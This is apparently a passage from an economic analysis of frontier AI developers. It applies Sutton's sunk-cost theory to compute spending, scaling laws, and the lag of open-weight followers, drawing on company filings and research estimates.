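Company accounts have the opposite problem, because they include research but mix it with other costs. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Financial Times figures for 2025. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on R&D, which was 56 percent of its spending and more than its revenue of $13 billion. Almost $6 billion went to sales and marketing. The remaining $9 billion or so included the cost of running models for users.

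More detail is available for Anthropic, which published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The first version, filed on October 26, 2026, covered results to the end of June. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company added the third quarter in an amendment a week later, and that the amendment's figures for 2026 are unaudited.

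In the table, the 2023 revenue figure comes from IANS and the 2023 compute figure from Epoch AI. The later figures come from the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Compute ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.041 | 0.433 | 10.6 |
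| January to September 2025 | 2.545 | 4.381 | 1.72 |
| January to June 2026 | 16.286 | 8.945 | 0.55 |
| July to September 2026 | 16.956 | 9.863 | 0.58 |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on computing, about 90 times what it spent in 2023. Epoch AI calculates that this spending has been quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's has been tripling. Both have grown faster than the cost of single training runs, which Cottier and colleagues found grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, but the companies' totals include the computing used to serve a growing number of customers.

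The amount of computing a dollar buys also varies over time. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill, $5.0 billion, was for capacity under short-term commitments. The company said this capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Some of the quarter's increase therefore reflects higher prices rather than larger models or more research. Short contracts would make it easier to enter and leave the model layer, but they can be an expensive way to buy computing.

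In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion directly on serving paying customers and another $9.7 billion on R&D, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The $9.7 billion is probably the entire R&D budget, including researchers' pay. Kahn describes it as computing and infrastructure costs, but that cannot be right if the company's whole computing and infrastructure bill, including what it used to serve customers, was $8.945 billion. Even if all $2.4 billion went on computing, that bill would leave about $6.5 billion for R&D, free users and other purposes.

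Staying at the frontier evidently requires less than the $19 billion OpenAI spent on R&D alone in 2025. Anthropic's R&D compute, staff and other costs that year came to about $7 billion in Epoch AI's breakdown, little more than a third as much. Yet by November 2026 the two companies' best public models were level on Epoch AI's capability index. The minimum is hard to identify because companies set their budgets partly in response to their rivals and the size of the market. Even so, $7 billion a year is far more than most companies could raise for a product that might fail.

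### Commitments of $900 billion

The largest numbers in news reports are for long-term contracts. Kahn counted up to $750 billion of computing purchases and leases in Anthropic's October filing. The total was $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment and $900.9 billion in a later figure. These sums cover both R&D and serving customers, and some of the contracts run until 2045. Comparing them with one year's revenue, or treating them as the cost of developing a model, makes staying at the frontier look far more expensive than it is.

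Of the $895.4 billion in commitments, Anthropic has to spend $70 billion within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is about 1.8 times its third-quarter rate of spending on compute. Anthropic's stock market listing, one of the largest share sales in history, sold 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It raised about $79 billion before fees, enough to pay for little more than a year of these commitments.

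Long contracts also make part of the cost of serving users fixed over a year or two. A developer that loses customers needs fewer chips, but Anthropic owes much of the money under its contracts however much its customers use, and many of those customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. These contracts still do not give a large developer the same advantage as R&D does, because the computing it needs to serve customers grows with their number.

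### Fixed cost relative to demand

Goldstein and Salib correctly argue that a fixed cost matters only relative to demand, and this is the right test for the premise. By their figures, the fixed cost was less than 8 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but they counted only a single training run. OpenAI's R&D budget that year was about 19 times the cost of that run.

The next table repeats their calculation with R&D spending in place of the single run. The 2026 figures for OpenAI are rough. They assume that half of its $50 billion in computing spending goes to R&D, as in 2025, and that its revenue for the year is about $40 billion. Its annualized revenue was about $21 billion at the start of the year and was heading for $70 billion in November. The $21 billion is the combined total in You and Bye minus Sacra's figure for Anthropic.

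| | Fixed cost included | Fixed cost ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Fixed cost ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2025, Goldstein and Salib | One training run | 1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI 2025 | All R&D | 19 | 13 | 1.46 |
| OpenAI 2026 | R&D compute only | 25 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic 2025 | R&D compute only | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | All R&D | 9.7 | 16.3 | 0.6 |

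On 2026 figures, the fixed cost of staying at the frontier is around 60 percent of a leading developer's revenue, and somewhat more at OpenAI once researchers' pay is included. That is about eight times the ratio Goldstein and Salib used. The trend favors them, since revenue has recently grown faster than R&D at both companies, but it may not continue. Anthropic's compute bill rose from 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58 percent in the third, although expensive short-term capacity explains part of the increase. Nolan reported that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue over the same period. Demand here means the money customers pay, so a price war could raise the ratio even while usage grew.

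These figures also give a rough estimate of how many such companies the market could support. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left after paying the direct cost of serving its customers, or 1.4 times its R&D budget. In August it took about a third of the generative AI market's revenue. If the rest of that revenue were equally profitable and all went to frontier developers, the market could fund about four R&D budgets of that size. Anthropic also spent nearly $5 billion in that half-year on marketing, administration and other costs. If every developer had to do the same, the market could fund only about three.

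## Why a larger market may not support more developers

A larger market would have room for more than three or four frontier developers if research budgets stayed at their present size, but under Premise 2 they would not. Developers compete by spending on better models, and a larger market makes a better model worth more, so spending rises with revenue. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether costs or the market will grow faster. In *Sunk costs and market structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton gave a reason to expect them to grow together. He developed his theory mainly for food industries, where firms spent heavily on advertising, but the reasoning applies equally to spending on research.

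### A fixed cost of entry

Suppose first that technology sets the cost of entering a market, for example because every firm needs a factory of a certain minimum size. Economists call this an exogenous sunk cost, because firms do not choose how large it is. All firms sell the same product, and each unit costs c to produce. Customers spend a total of S on the product, whatever its price.

In what economists call Cournot competition, every firm decides how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. A firm that supplies one more unit earns the price P on it but pushes the price down slightly on everything else it sells. This costs a large firm more than a small one. With N equal firms, the extra revenue from one more unit is P(1 − 1/N), and firms expand until that equals the cost of the unit:

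P(1 − 1/N) = c

A fraction 1/N of the price is therefore left after production costs. Each firm has revenue of S/N, so it has S/N² left to set against its entry cost, F. New firms keep arriving until S/N² has fallen to F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

If S is 100 and F is 4, there is room for five firms. Each takes in 20 and has a fifth of that, or 4, left to cover the entry cost. If S rises to 400, there is room for ten firms. Each takes in 40 and has a tenth of that left, which is again 4. The market has quadrupled but the number of firms has only doubled, because more competitors mean thinner margins. In an MIT lecture on entry, Ellison derives the same square-root rule for differentiated products, using ice cream stands spread around an island's beach.

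Recent experience in AI fits this version badly. Korinek and Vipra listed four leading developers in November 2024: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled during 2026, and Anthropic's grew faster. If the entry cost stays constant, a market that triples should support about seven firms instead of four. But by November 2026, Parekh described a race between two. A year is a short time for new firms to appear, though, and costs could have risen for reasons unrelated to market size.

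### A cost that firms choose

In this version of the model, each firm chooses the quality of its product, u, and pays a sunk cost of u^γ for it. This is an endogenous sunk cost. The exponent γ determines how steeply the cost rises with quality. If γ is 4, doubling quality multiplies the sunk cost by 16. Customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar, so they would pay twice as much for twice the quality. Producing a unit still costs c, whatever its quality. Firms first decide whether to enter, then choose their quality, and then compete as before.

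Since customers care about quality per dollar, it helps to measure output in units of quality. A firm with quality u produces each of these at a cost of c/u. If R is the price of a unit of quality and s is the firm's share of all revenue, the earlier condition becomes

R(1 − s) = c/u

The firm keeps a fraction s of its revenue after production costs, and its revenue is sS, so its gross profit is Ss².

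Suppose that the other N − 1 firms all have quality v. Each has a share of (1 − s)/(N − 1), and the same condition holds for them with v in place of u. Dividing one condition by the other and solving for s gives

s = 1 − 1/(u/v + 1/(N − 1))

When u equals v, this is simply 1/N. From that point, a firm that raises its quality by 1 percent increases its share by about (N − 1)²/N percent. Its gross profit depends on the square of its share, so it goes up by twice that percentage. Its sunk cost goes up by about γ percent. The firm stops improving its product when the extra profit no longer exceeds the extra cost, which happens when

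2 × (N − 1)²/N × S/N² = γ × u^γ

Firms also enter until gross profit only just covers the sunk cost, so S/N² = u^γ. These two quantities appear on opposite sides of the previous equation and cancel, leaving

(N − 1)²/N = γ/2

The size of the market no longer appears in the condition. With γ = 4, the condition becomes N² − 4N + 1 = 0, and N is about 3.7. N is about 6.9 with γ = 10 and about 11.9 with γ = 20. Because the number of firms must be whole, the market has room for three, six or eleven firms, respectively.

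With γ = 4 and rounding ignored, each firm spends about 7.2 on quality when S is 100. When S is 400, each spends about 28.7 and its product is 41 percent better. All the additional gross profit goes into improving the product, so none is left to pay for another firm.

The result agrees with Sutton's equations as restated in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011). The cost function there is slightly more general because it separates a fixed setup cost from spending on quality. Market size then still affects the number of firms, but only through one term that shrinks towards zero as the market grows, leaving the condition above.

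The setup cost also creates a threshold. *İçsel Batık Maliyetler ve Piyasa Yapısı* (Arvas, 2014), a Turkish commentary on Sutton's theory, explains that firms begin to compete in quality only when the market reaches a critical size. Below that size, firms offer the minimum quality and a growing market attracts more of them, as in the simple case. A young industry can therefore add firms for some time before the limit matters. The limit is also only a maximum number of firms. *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews later work, called the "bounds approach", which predicts how fragmented an industry can become, though history and accident may leave it with fewer firms.

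British manufacturing provides some evidence for the distinction between the two kinds of cost. Symeonidis (1999), in *Price Competition and Market Structure*, followed narrowly defined industries from 1958 to 1977. Where research and advertising were unimportant, larger markets were less concentrated. In industries that spent heavily on either, this relationship broke down, as Sutton's theory predicts. British industry in the 1960s was very different from software and AI, but the finding suggests that the mechanism operates in real markets as well as in theory.

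### What scaling laws imply about the number of developers

The figures in this part illustrate how the theory would apply to AI and are not estimates. Let C be a developer's R&D compute, and suppose that the quality customers pay for grows as C^α. (This α is different from the "alpha" in Sutton's later work on technology, which measures how far a firm can benefit from its research spending, according to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations*.) Reaching quality u then takes compute proportional to u^(1/α). If the price of compute is constant, γ = 1/α.

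| α | γ | Extra price customers would pay for ten times the R&D compute | Room for firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 78% | 3.7 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 26% | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 12% | 11.9 |

Steeper diminishing returns leave room for more developers. When a small improvement takes ten times the computing, extra spending gains few customers, so companies have less reason to outspend each other. They settle on smaller budgets relative to the market, and more of them can cover their costs.

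Goldstein and Salib argue that capability follows a power law in training compute, so doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, and newcomers can get close to the frontier cheaply. This can be read as a claim about α. If "several" means three and customers pay in proportion to performance, α is about 0.1 and the market can support nearly seven equal developers, however much it grows. That is more than the four that Goldstein and Salib count at the leading edge, but it is still an oligopoly.

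Goldstein and Salib's argument relies mostly on followers that are nearly as good as the leaders, and the economic model gives this part of the argument less support. With α at 0.1, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute has an AI model 79 percent as good. Six leaders would charge 1.2 times the running cost, so customers would pay the follower at most 0.95 times the running cost, and it would lose money on every answer. The follower can survive if its AI model is cheaper to run, or if better methods have made the leaders' old level of quality cheap to reach. The economic model assumes that neither happens, while Goldstein and Salib rely on both.

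The exponent in a published scaling law describes prediction error, so it can't be used directly as α. There is no particular reason to expect customers to pay twice as much for a model with half the error. If α were equal to the exponent of about 0.05 that OpenAI's researchers found, AI would be in the last row of the table.

Benchmark scores have the same problem, because one test result is compatible with different values of α. Suppose a model with ten times the compute answers 99 percent of a test correctly instead of 90 percent. Its score is 10 percent higher, and if customers pay in proportion to the score, α is about 0.04 and there is room for 14 developers. But the model also makes a tenth as many errors, and a company that has to pay someone to fix each one might value it ten times as much. In that case α is 1, and there is room for two developers.

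We could estimate α from how much more customers pay for a model because its developer spent more on R&D. Market prices measure this only roughly, since the more expensive model often costs more to run, is newer, or comes from a company the customer already uses. The extra amount probably also differs between customers. A power law in training compute is therefore good evidence of what developers can build, but not much evidence of how many developers the market can support.

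### Differentiated models and price competition

Sutton's quality model assumes products differ only in quality. Goldstein and Salib object that AI models also differ in other ways. Some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at writing code while another solves more math problems. Customers might keep paying several developers even if one had the best or cheapest model on average.

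A simpler model, originally by the economist Richard Schmalensee, can include such attachments. Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, sets it out for advertising, but the spending could equally be on research. The price is fixed, and firms compete for customers only through their spending, A. A firm's share of the market is

A^r ÷ (the sum of A^r over all firms)

where r measures how readily customers move to the firm that spends more. If one firm spends twice as much as another, it has 2^r times the sales.

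When r is between 1 and 2, the number of firms approaches r/(r − 1) as the market grows, which is three firms if r is 1.5 and five if r is 1.25. When r is 1 or less, the number of firms keeps rising without limit as the market grows, even though each firm chooses its own research budget. Premise 2 would therefore fail if attachments were strong enough.

The profit margin does not appear in r/(r − 1). In this model, higher margins do not make room for more developers because they also increase the reward for winning a customer, which leads developers to spend more on research. Differentiation does make room, because it makes customers less responsive to a rival's extra spending.

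The value of r for AI is hard to estimate. OpenAI spent well over twice as much on R&D as Anthropic in 2025, yet by late 2026 Anthropic had the higher revenue. Customers may respond only weakly to research spending, or Anthropic may have got better results for its money. Only the first explanation would leave room for more developers.

Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that the market for AI models was close to Bertrand competition, in which firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals the running cost. Ellison points out that gross profit then disappears as soon as there is a second firm, so an industry that worked this way would have room for only one developer at each level of quality. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the economics of AI companies, also describes models as largely undifferentiated and easy to switch between, and predicts that competition will push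 prices towards the cost of running them.

In the first half of 2026, price competition was still milder than in Sutton's model, let alone Bertrand's. The direct cost of serving paying customers took about 15 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which left a margin of 85 percent. Three equal Cournot competitors would have margins of a third. Part of the gap may come from a shortage of computing, because a price war is pointless when no developer has the capacity to serve the customers it would win. The 85 percent also leaves out the cost of free users.

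If competition became harsher, the effect on the number of developers would be uncertain in theory, because firms with lower profits might also cut their research. Symeonidis found a clearer effect in British manufacturing. In the 1950s, nearly half of the sector was subject to agreements that restricted competition, many of which fixed prices. A 1956 law led firms to abandon these agreements from 1959. The affected industries became more concentrated relative to those that had no significant agreements. The share of the five largest firms rose by about 6 percentage points where sunk costs were exogenous, and the effect seems to have been no weaker in industries with heavy research or advertising.

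In the separated industry, all developers would rent computing on the same terms. If that led them to compete harder on price, it could leave fewer developers. Symeonidis concludes more generally that governments cannot impose an industry structure too fragmented to survive stronger competition.

### Amodei's case for three or four developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a market much like Sutton's in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects high entry costs to leave a small number of companies, as in cloud computing, and puts that number at "three, maybe four". He does not expect a monopoly, because AI lacks the network effects that helped Facebook. He added that someone with $100 billion to invest would have to bet on matching the incumbents' expertise, and would reduce everyone's margins by entering.

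Amodei cites the Cournot model to explain why a few developers could stay profitable, and also argues that AI models are more differentiated than cloud services. Patel objected that the three leading companies were not making a profit. Sutton's model shows how incumbents could profit without attracting another firm. With γ = 4 and S = 100, three firms would each earn a gross profit of 11.1, spend 7.4 on quality and keep 3.7. If a fourth firm joined, each would earn a gross profit of only 6.25 and spend 7.0, so all four would lose money. A potential entrant that anticipated these losses would stay out.

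Amodei heads one of the three or four companies, so he has an interest in telling investors that the industry will be profitable and hard to enter. His prediction is better evidence of how a leading developer sees the market than of how the market will turn out.

Amodei blames current losses on the speed of growth. In a stylized example, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion the following year and costs $1 billion to run. It earns $2 billion over its life, but the company meanwhile spends $10 billion training the next model and reports a loss. Patel replied that training the next model is part of the business, since a developer that stopped would keep its margins for only a couple of months. Sutton's model supports Patel, because a developer can remain at the frontier only if it can pay for the next model, and a profit on the last one does not guarantee that it can.

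Sutton's model has no growth phase, because firms know the size of the market when they choose their quality, whereas AI developers have to guess it. If firms in the γ = 4 example each spent 28.7 expecting a market of 400, and the market turned out to be 100, each would make a gross profit of 7.2 and a net loss of 21.5. Investors who believe in the larger market may finance several such firms for years, which would delay the kind of shake-out that Korinek and Vipra describe.

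The risk of misjudging demand also limits spending. Amodei told Patel that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing for a surge in demand that came a year late. Fortune (2026) reported this as Amodei's reason for spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies. A leading developer that spends cautiously leaves more room for other developers than Sutton's model would suggest, at least until demand is easier to predict.

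Amodei also says that the returns to computing are logarithmic, so a developer will spend a moderate fraction of its business on training, perhaps half of its compute. If that fraction stays constant, spending grows with the market, as premise 2 requires. But logarithmic returns diminish faster than any power law, so the effective γ rises as budgets grow. If what customers would pay also grew logarithmically, each tenfold increase in R&D spending would raise γ by about 2.3 and make room for a little over one more developer, so the limit on the number of developers would rise very slowly.

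The other remark is that the rapid increase in training costs has to end. Amodei says that the industry's computing is tripling every year, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year. Eventually a new model might cost about as much to train as the one before. If the AI market then kept growing by 15 percent a year, it would quadruple in ten years and, by the square-root rule, have room for twice as many developers. Premise 2 would then fail, unless developers found something else to spend the money on.

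Amodei also raised the counterargument that AI models may become able to build other AI models, which could spread the ability to develop them through the whole economy. He thinks this would happen well after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that it would turn every other product into a commodity too.

### Whether a few developers would be bad for innovation

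Goldstein and Salib's view that today's concentration may be close to ideal rests on the idea of a "sweet spot" in competition, which they credit to the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Innovation is fastest at an intermediate level of competition, because companies with no rivals have little reason to improve their products, while those that lose every advantage immediately cannot earn back the cost of research.

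The 1992 paper that Goldstein and Salib cite is mainly about the second half of this argument, that the prospect of temporary monopoly profits gives firms a reason to pay for research. The idea of a sweet spot comes from a 2005 study by Aghion, Howitt and three co-authors. Neither paper contains an estimate of the ideal number of AI developers, so placing four companies near the optimum is Goldstein and Salib's own judgment.

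Ford and Stern reach a related conclusion using Sutton's model. In their numerical example, as the market grows beyond the critical size, the number of firms falls from about 3.2 to 2.6 and the price rises by roughly a tenth. Quality rises much more than price, so customers get more for each dollar. Judging the market only by its number of firms would miss this gain. However, the example does not account for harms unrelated to price or quality, such as an economy's dependence on two or three suppliers.

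These arguments do not refute premise 2, because they concern whether concentration is harmful rather than whether it will happen. The Aghion-Howitt argument also depends on how quickly followers catch up. If they take too long, the leaders can overcharge for years, and if they catch up too quickly, nobody earns enough from a frontier model to pay for the next one.

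## How cheaply and how closely followers catch up

In Sutton's model, a developer with a slightly worse AI model can survive only if that model is cheaper to run or the leaders' old level of quality has become cheap to reach. Fast followers, which reach a capability some months after the leader and usually at lower cost, depend on these conditions. Premise 3 is that they still cannot take enough customers from the frontier developers. Some of the evidence on this concerns how cheaply followers catch up and some concerns how closely, so it looks contradictory at first.

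### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The paper also reports that the language model GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

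Cheaper chips explain part of the fall. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Better algorithms and training data contribute more, because they reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. Followers also know what works, so they can skip many of the leaders' experiments.

The usual estimate of how fast algorithms improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, amount of training data and error in predicting standard texts. It fits a scaling law in which a later publication date has the same effect as a larger model or more data. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval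 of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching a year-old result takes about 35 percent of the compute needed a year ago. The estimate covers only pretraining, and the data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Most newer estimates show faster progress. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, reviewed them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, halving roughly every three and a half months, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of about tenfold, with individual estimates from twofold to 400-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced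 AI, has a median of sixteenfold and a weighted average of about sixtyfold.

These estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Few developers disclose their training compute, and most tests stop being informative within a few years. Ho also points out that the 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good software at any one time, which is false. Correcting this could make the growth rate much lower, by as much as a factor of nine according to one critic. But the study also missed nearly everything developers have learned about training a model after pretraining, so its estimate could instead be too low. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds algorithmic gains of about threefold a year, which is close to the eight-month halving, but it measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

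### Following cheaply and following closely

Suppose a leader's training budget rose from $1 billion to $3 billion over the past year, the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every eight months, and chip prices stay the same. To match the leader's model from 12 months ago, a follower needs 35 percent of the compute the leader used. This costs about $350 million, or 12 percent of the leader's current budget.

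Matching the leader's model from three months ago is far more expensive. The leader's budget was already about $2.3 billion then, and better algorithms have since cut the cost by only 23 percent. The follower must therefore spend nearly $1.8 billion, or 59 percent of the leader's current budget.

In general, if the compute for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *a* each year and the follower is *L* years behind,

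follower's cost ÷ leader's current budget = 1 ÷ (3*a*)^*L*

The table applies the formula to Ho and colleagues' estimate and to the middle and ends of Ho's more recent range.

| Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | 12 months behind | 6 months behind | 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17% | 41% | 64% |
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 12% | 34% | 59% |
| 10 times | 3% | 18% | 43% |
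| 50 times | 0.7% | 8% | 29% |

Including the 49 percent yearly improvement in chips, the figures that assume a halving every eight months fall to 8 percent for a one-year lag and 53 percent for a three-month lag.

Whichever estimate is right, a developer content to stay a year behind can therefore operate on a small fraction of a frontier budget. One that wants to stay only three months behind has fixed costs of the same order as the leader's, and if it has to sell its model at a discount, its position may be worse than the leader's. Goldstein and Salib are right that following is cheap, but this does not show that customers will have a cheap alternative nearly as good as the best model.

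The formula assumes that a follower spends its money the same way as the leader, only later. But a follower can skip some of the leader's experiments, so the formula probably overstates the cost for a developer that copies well.

### Whether the gap closes by itself

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the leaders. An improvement that lets a smaller company afford to reproduce last year's best model can also let the largest spender train a better one.

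An improvement that everyone shares does little to help a follower catch up. In the earlier power-law example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute had a model 79 percent as good as the leader's. If new methods make everyone's compute ten times as effective, both models become 26 percent better, and the follower's is still 79 percent as good.

Pilz and colleagues describe conditions that would change this. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders have little left to gain and followers can catch up. In trading or litigation, by contrast, a small advantage over an opponent may be very valuable however good both sides are. Leaders have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

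Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap will close anyway. They compare a leader whose training budget grows 3.57 times a year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on training every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4 times a year and algorithms that improve 2.8 times. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9 times a year, and the leader's about 14 times. Each model's prediction error is a fixed minimum plus a part that shrinks as compute grows, so the difference between them after *t* years is

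gap = *A*[(3.9^*t* × *C*₀)^(−α) − (14^*t* × *C*₀)^(−α)]

where *C*₀ is the compute that both start with, *A* is a constant and α is 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap between them must eventually shrink too. With the paper's values, both developers start 0.85 above the minimum error. The gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years and falls to 0.09 after ten, by which time the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as its rival. The timing depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

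Their evidence from real models is mixed. On a general knowledge test, the best cheap models, priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, moved closer to the best models at any price. But when the researchers used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. They also doubt that their argument applies to reinforcement learning, where a model can learn skills not found in human text, or to contests between AI systems.

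A larger problem is that customers do not pay for lower prediction error. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether followers catch up depends on how performance is measured. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the follower always catches up eventually. If it has no limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

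The gap between two models can look different depending on the kind of measure. If each step of a task carries a 1 percent chance of a fatal error, a model can complete tasks of about 69 steps half the time. If the chance of error falls to 0.5 percent, that length doubles to nearly 140 steps. Under a common scaling law, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, so a developer with 90 times the effective compute of its rival can always complete tasks twice as long. But as both developers add compute, their models' success rates on any fixed short task approach 100 percent.

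Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so she will eventually see little difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest project possible and will keep noticing the difference. Premise 3 is much more likely to hold if customers like the second engineer provide most of the revenue.

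The convergence argument also assumes that new algorithms help small and large developers equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing modern improvements from a small model one at a time. Together, the improvements raised training efficiency less than tenfold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' method implies for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

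When they extrapolated this pattern to 2023 budgets, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88 percent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help mainly at large scale, so developers with more compute have gained more from them. Ho points out that this is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below 2023 budgets.

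Even if the result is right, it matters more for a university or a hobbyist than for companies near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, over 50 times the largest scale in the extrapolation. Moonshot can use the same transformers as OpenAI at a scale where they work very well.

Compute remains a large advantage at the frontier, though. Mertens and Thompson (2026) attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences there to training compute in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. Among smaller models, some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others, so a skilled follower can make up for a lot of missing compute.

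### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, partly because nearly all the close Chinese followers publish their weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a public closed model reached that score. Epoch AI does something similar with its own capability index and with a separate cybersecurity index listed in its *Open-weight models*.

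In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results from its own tests. Some are short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Others require a model to break into a simulated company network over dozens of steps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so the difference corresponds to about 4.4 months of progress.

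| Source | Basis of comparison | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 4 months |
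| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | Open-weight models | About 7 months |

The lags range from three to seven months and are longer on specialized or lengthy work than on general tests. This pattern fits Fogelson and colleagues' argument, but it could have other causes. Developers may train their models specifically to do well on popular tests. AISI also warns that it has fewer network simulations than short tasks, and that it did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance.

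A lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, simply because 29 days had passed. Customers who rely on open-weight models face the longer lag.

Whether followers are getting closer depends on the measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The cybersecurity lag measured by AISI fell from 6–10 months for models released in 2025 to 4–7 months. Raschka's data show no steady trend in the lag at release, which was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

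*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against looking for a single trend, because each test was designed for the models of its time. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. A leading developer starts each era with a breakthrough, and the others then work out how it was done. The time open-weight models took to match the closed model that started an era halved from each era to the next. This trend rests on only two comparisons. It also measures the time needed to match the leader's first model of the era, and by the time open-weight models match it, the leader has usually released better ones.

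Which model leads depends on the test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Epoch AI's *AI software progress*). Mozilla reports that a follower, Kimi K3, took first place in a public ranking for building websites. In professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by a margin that corresponds to winning about 63 percent of direct comparisons.

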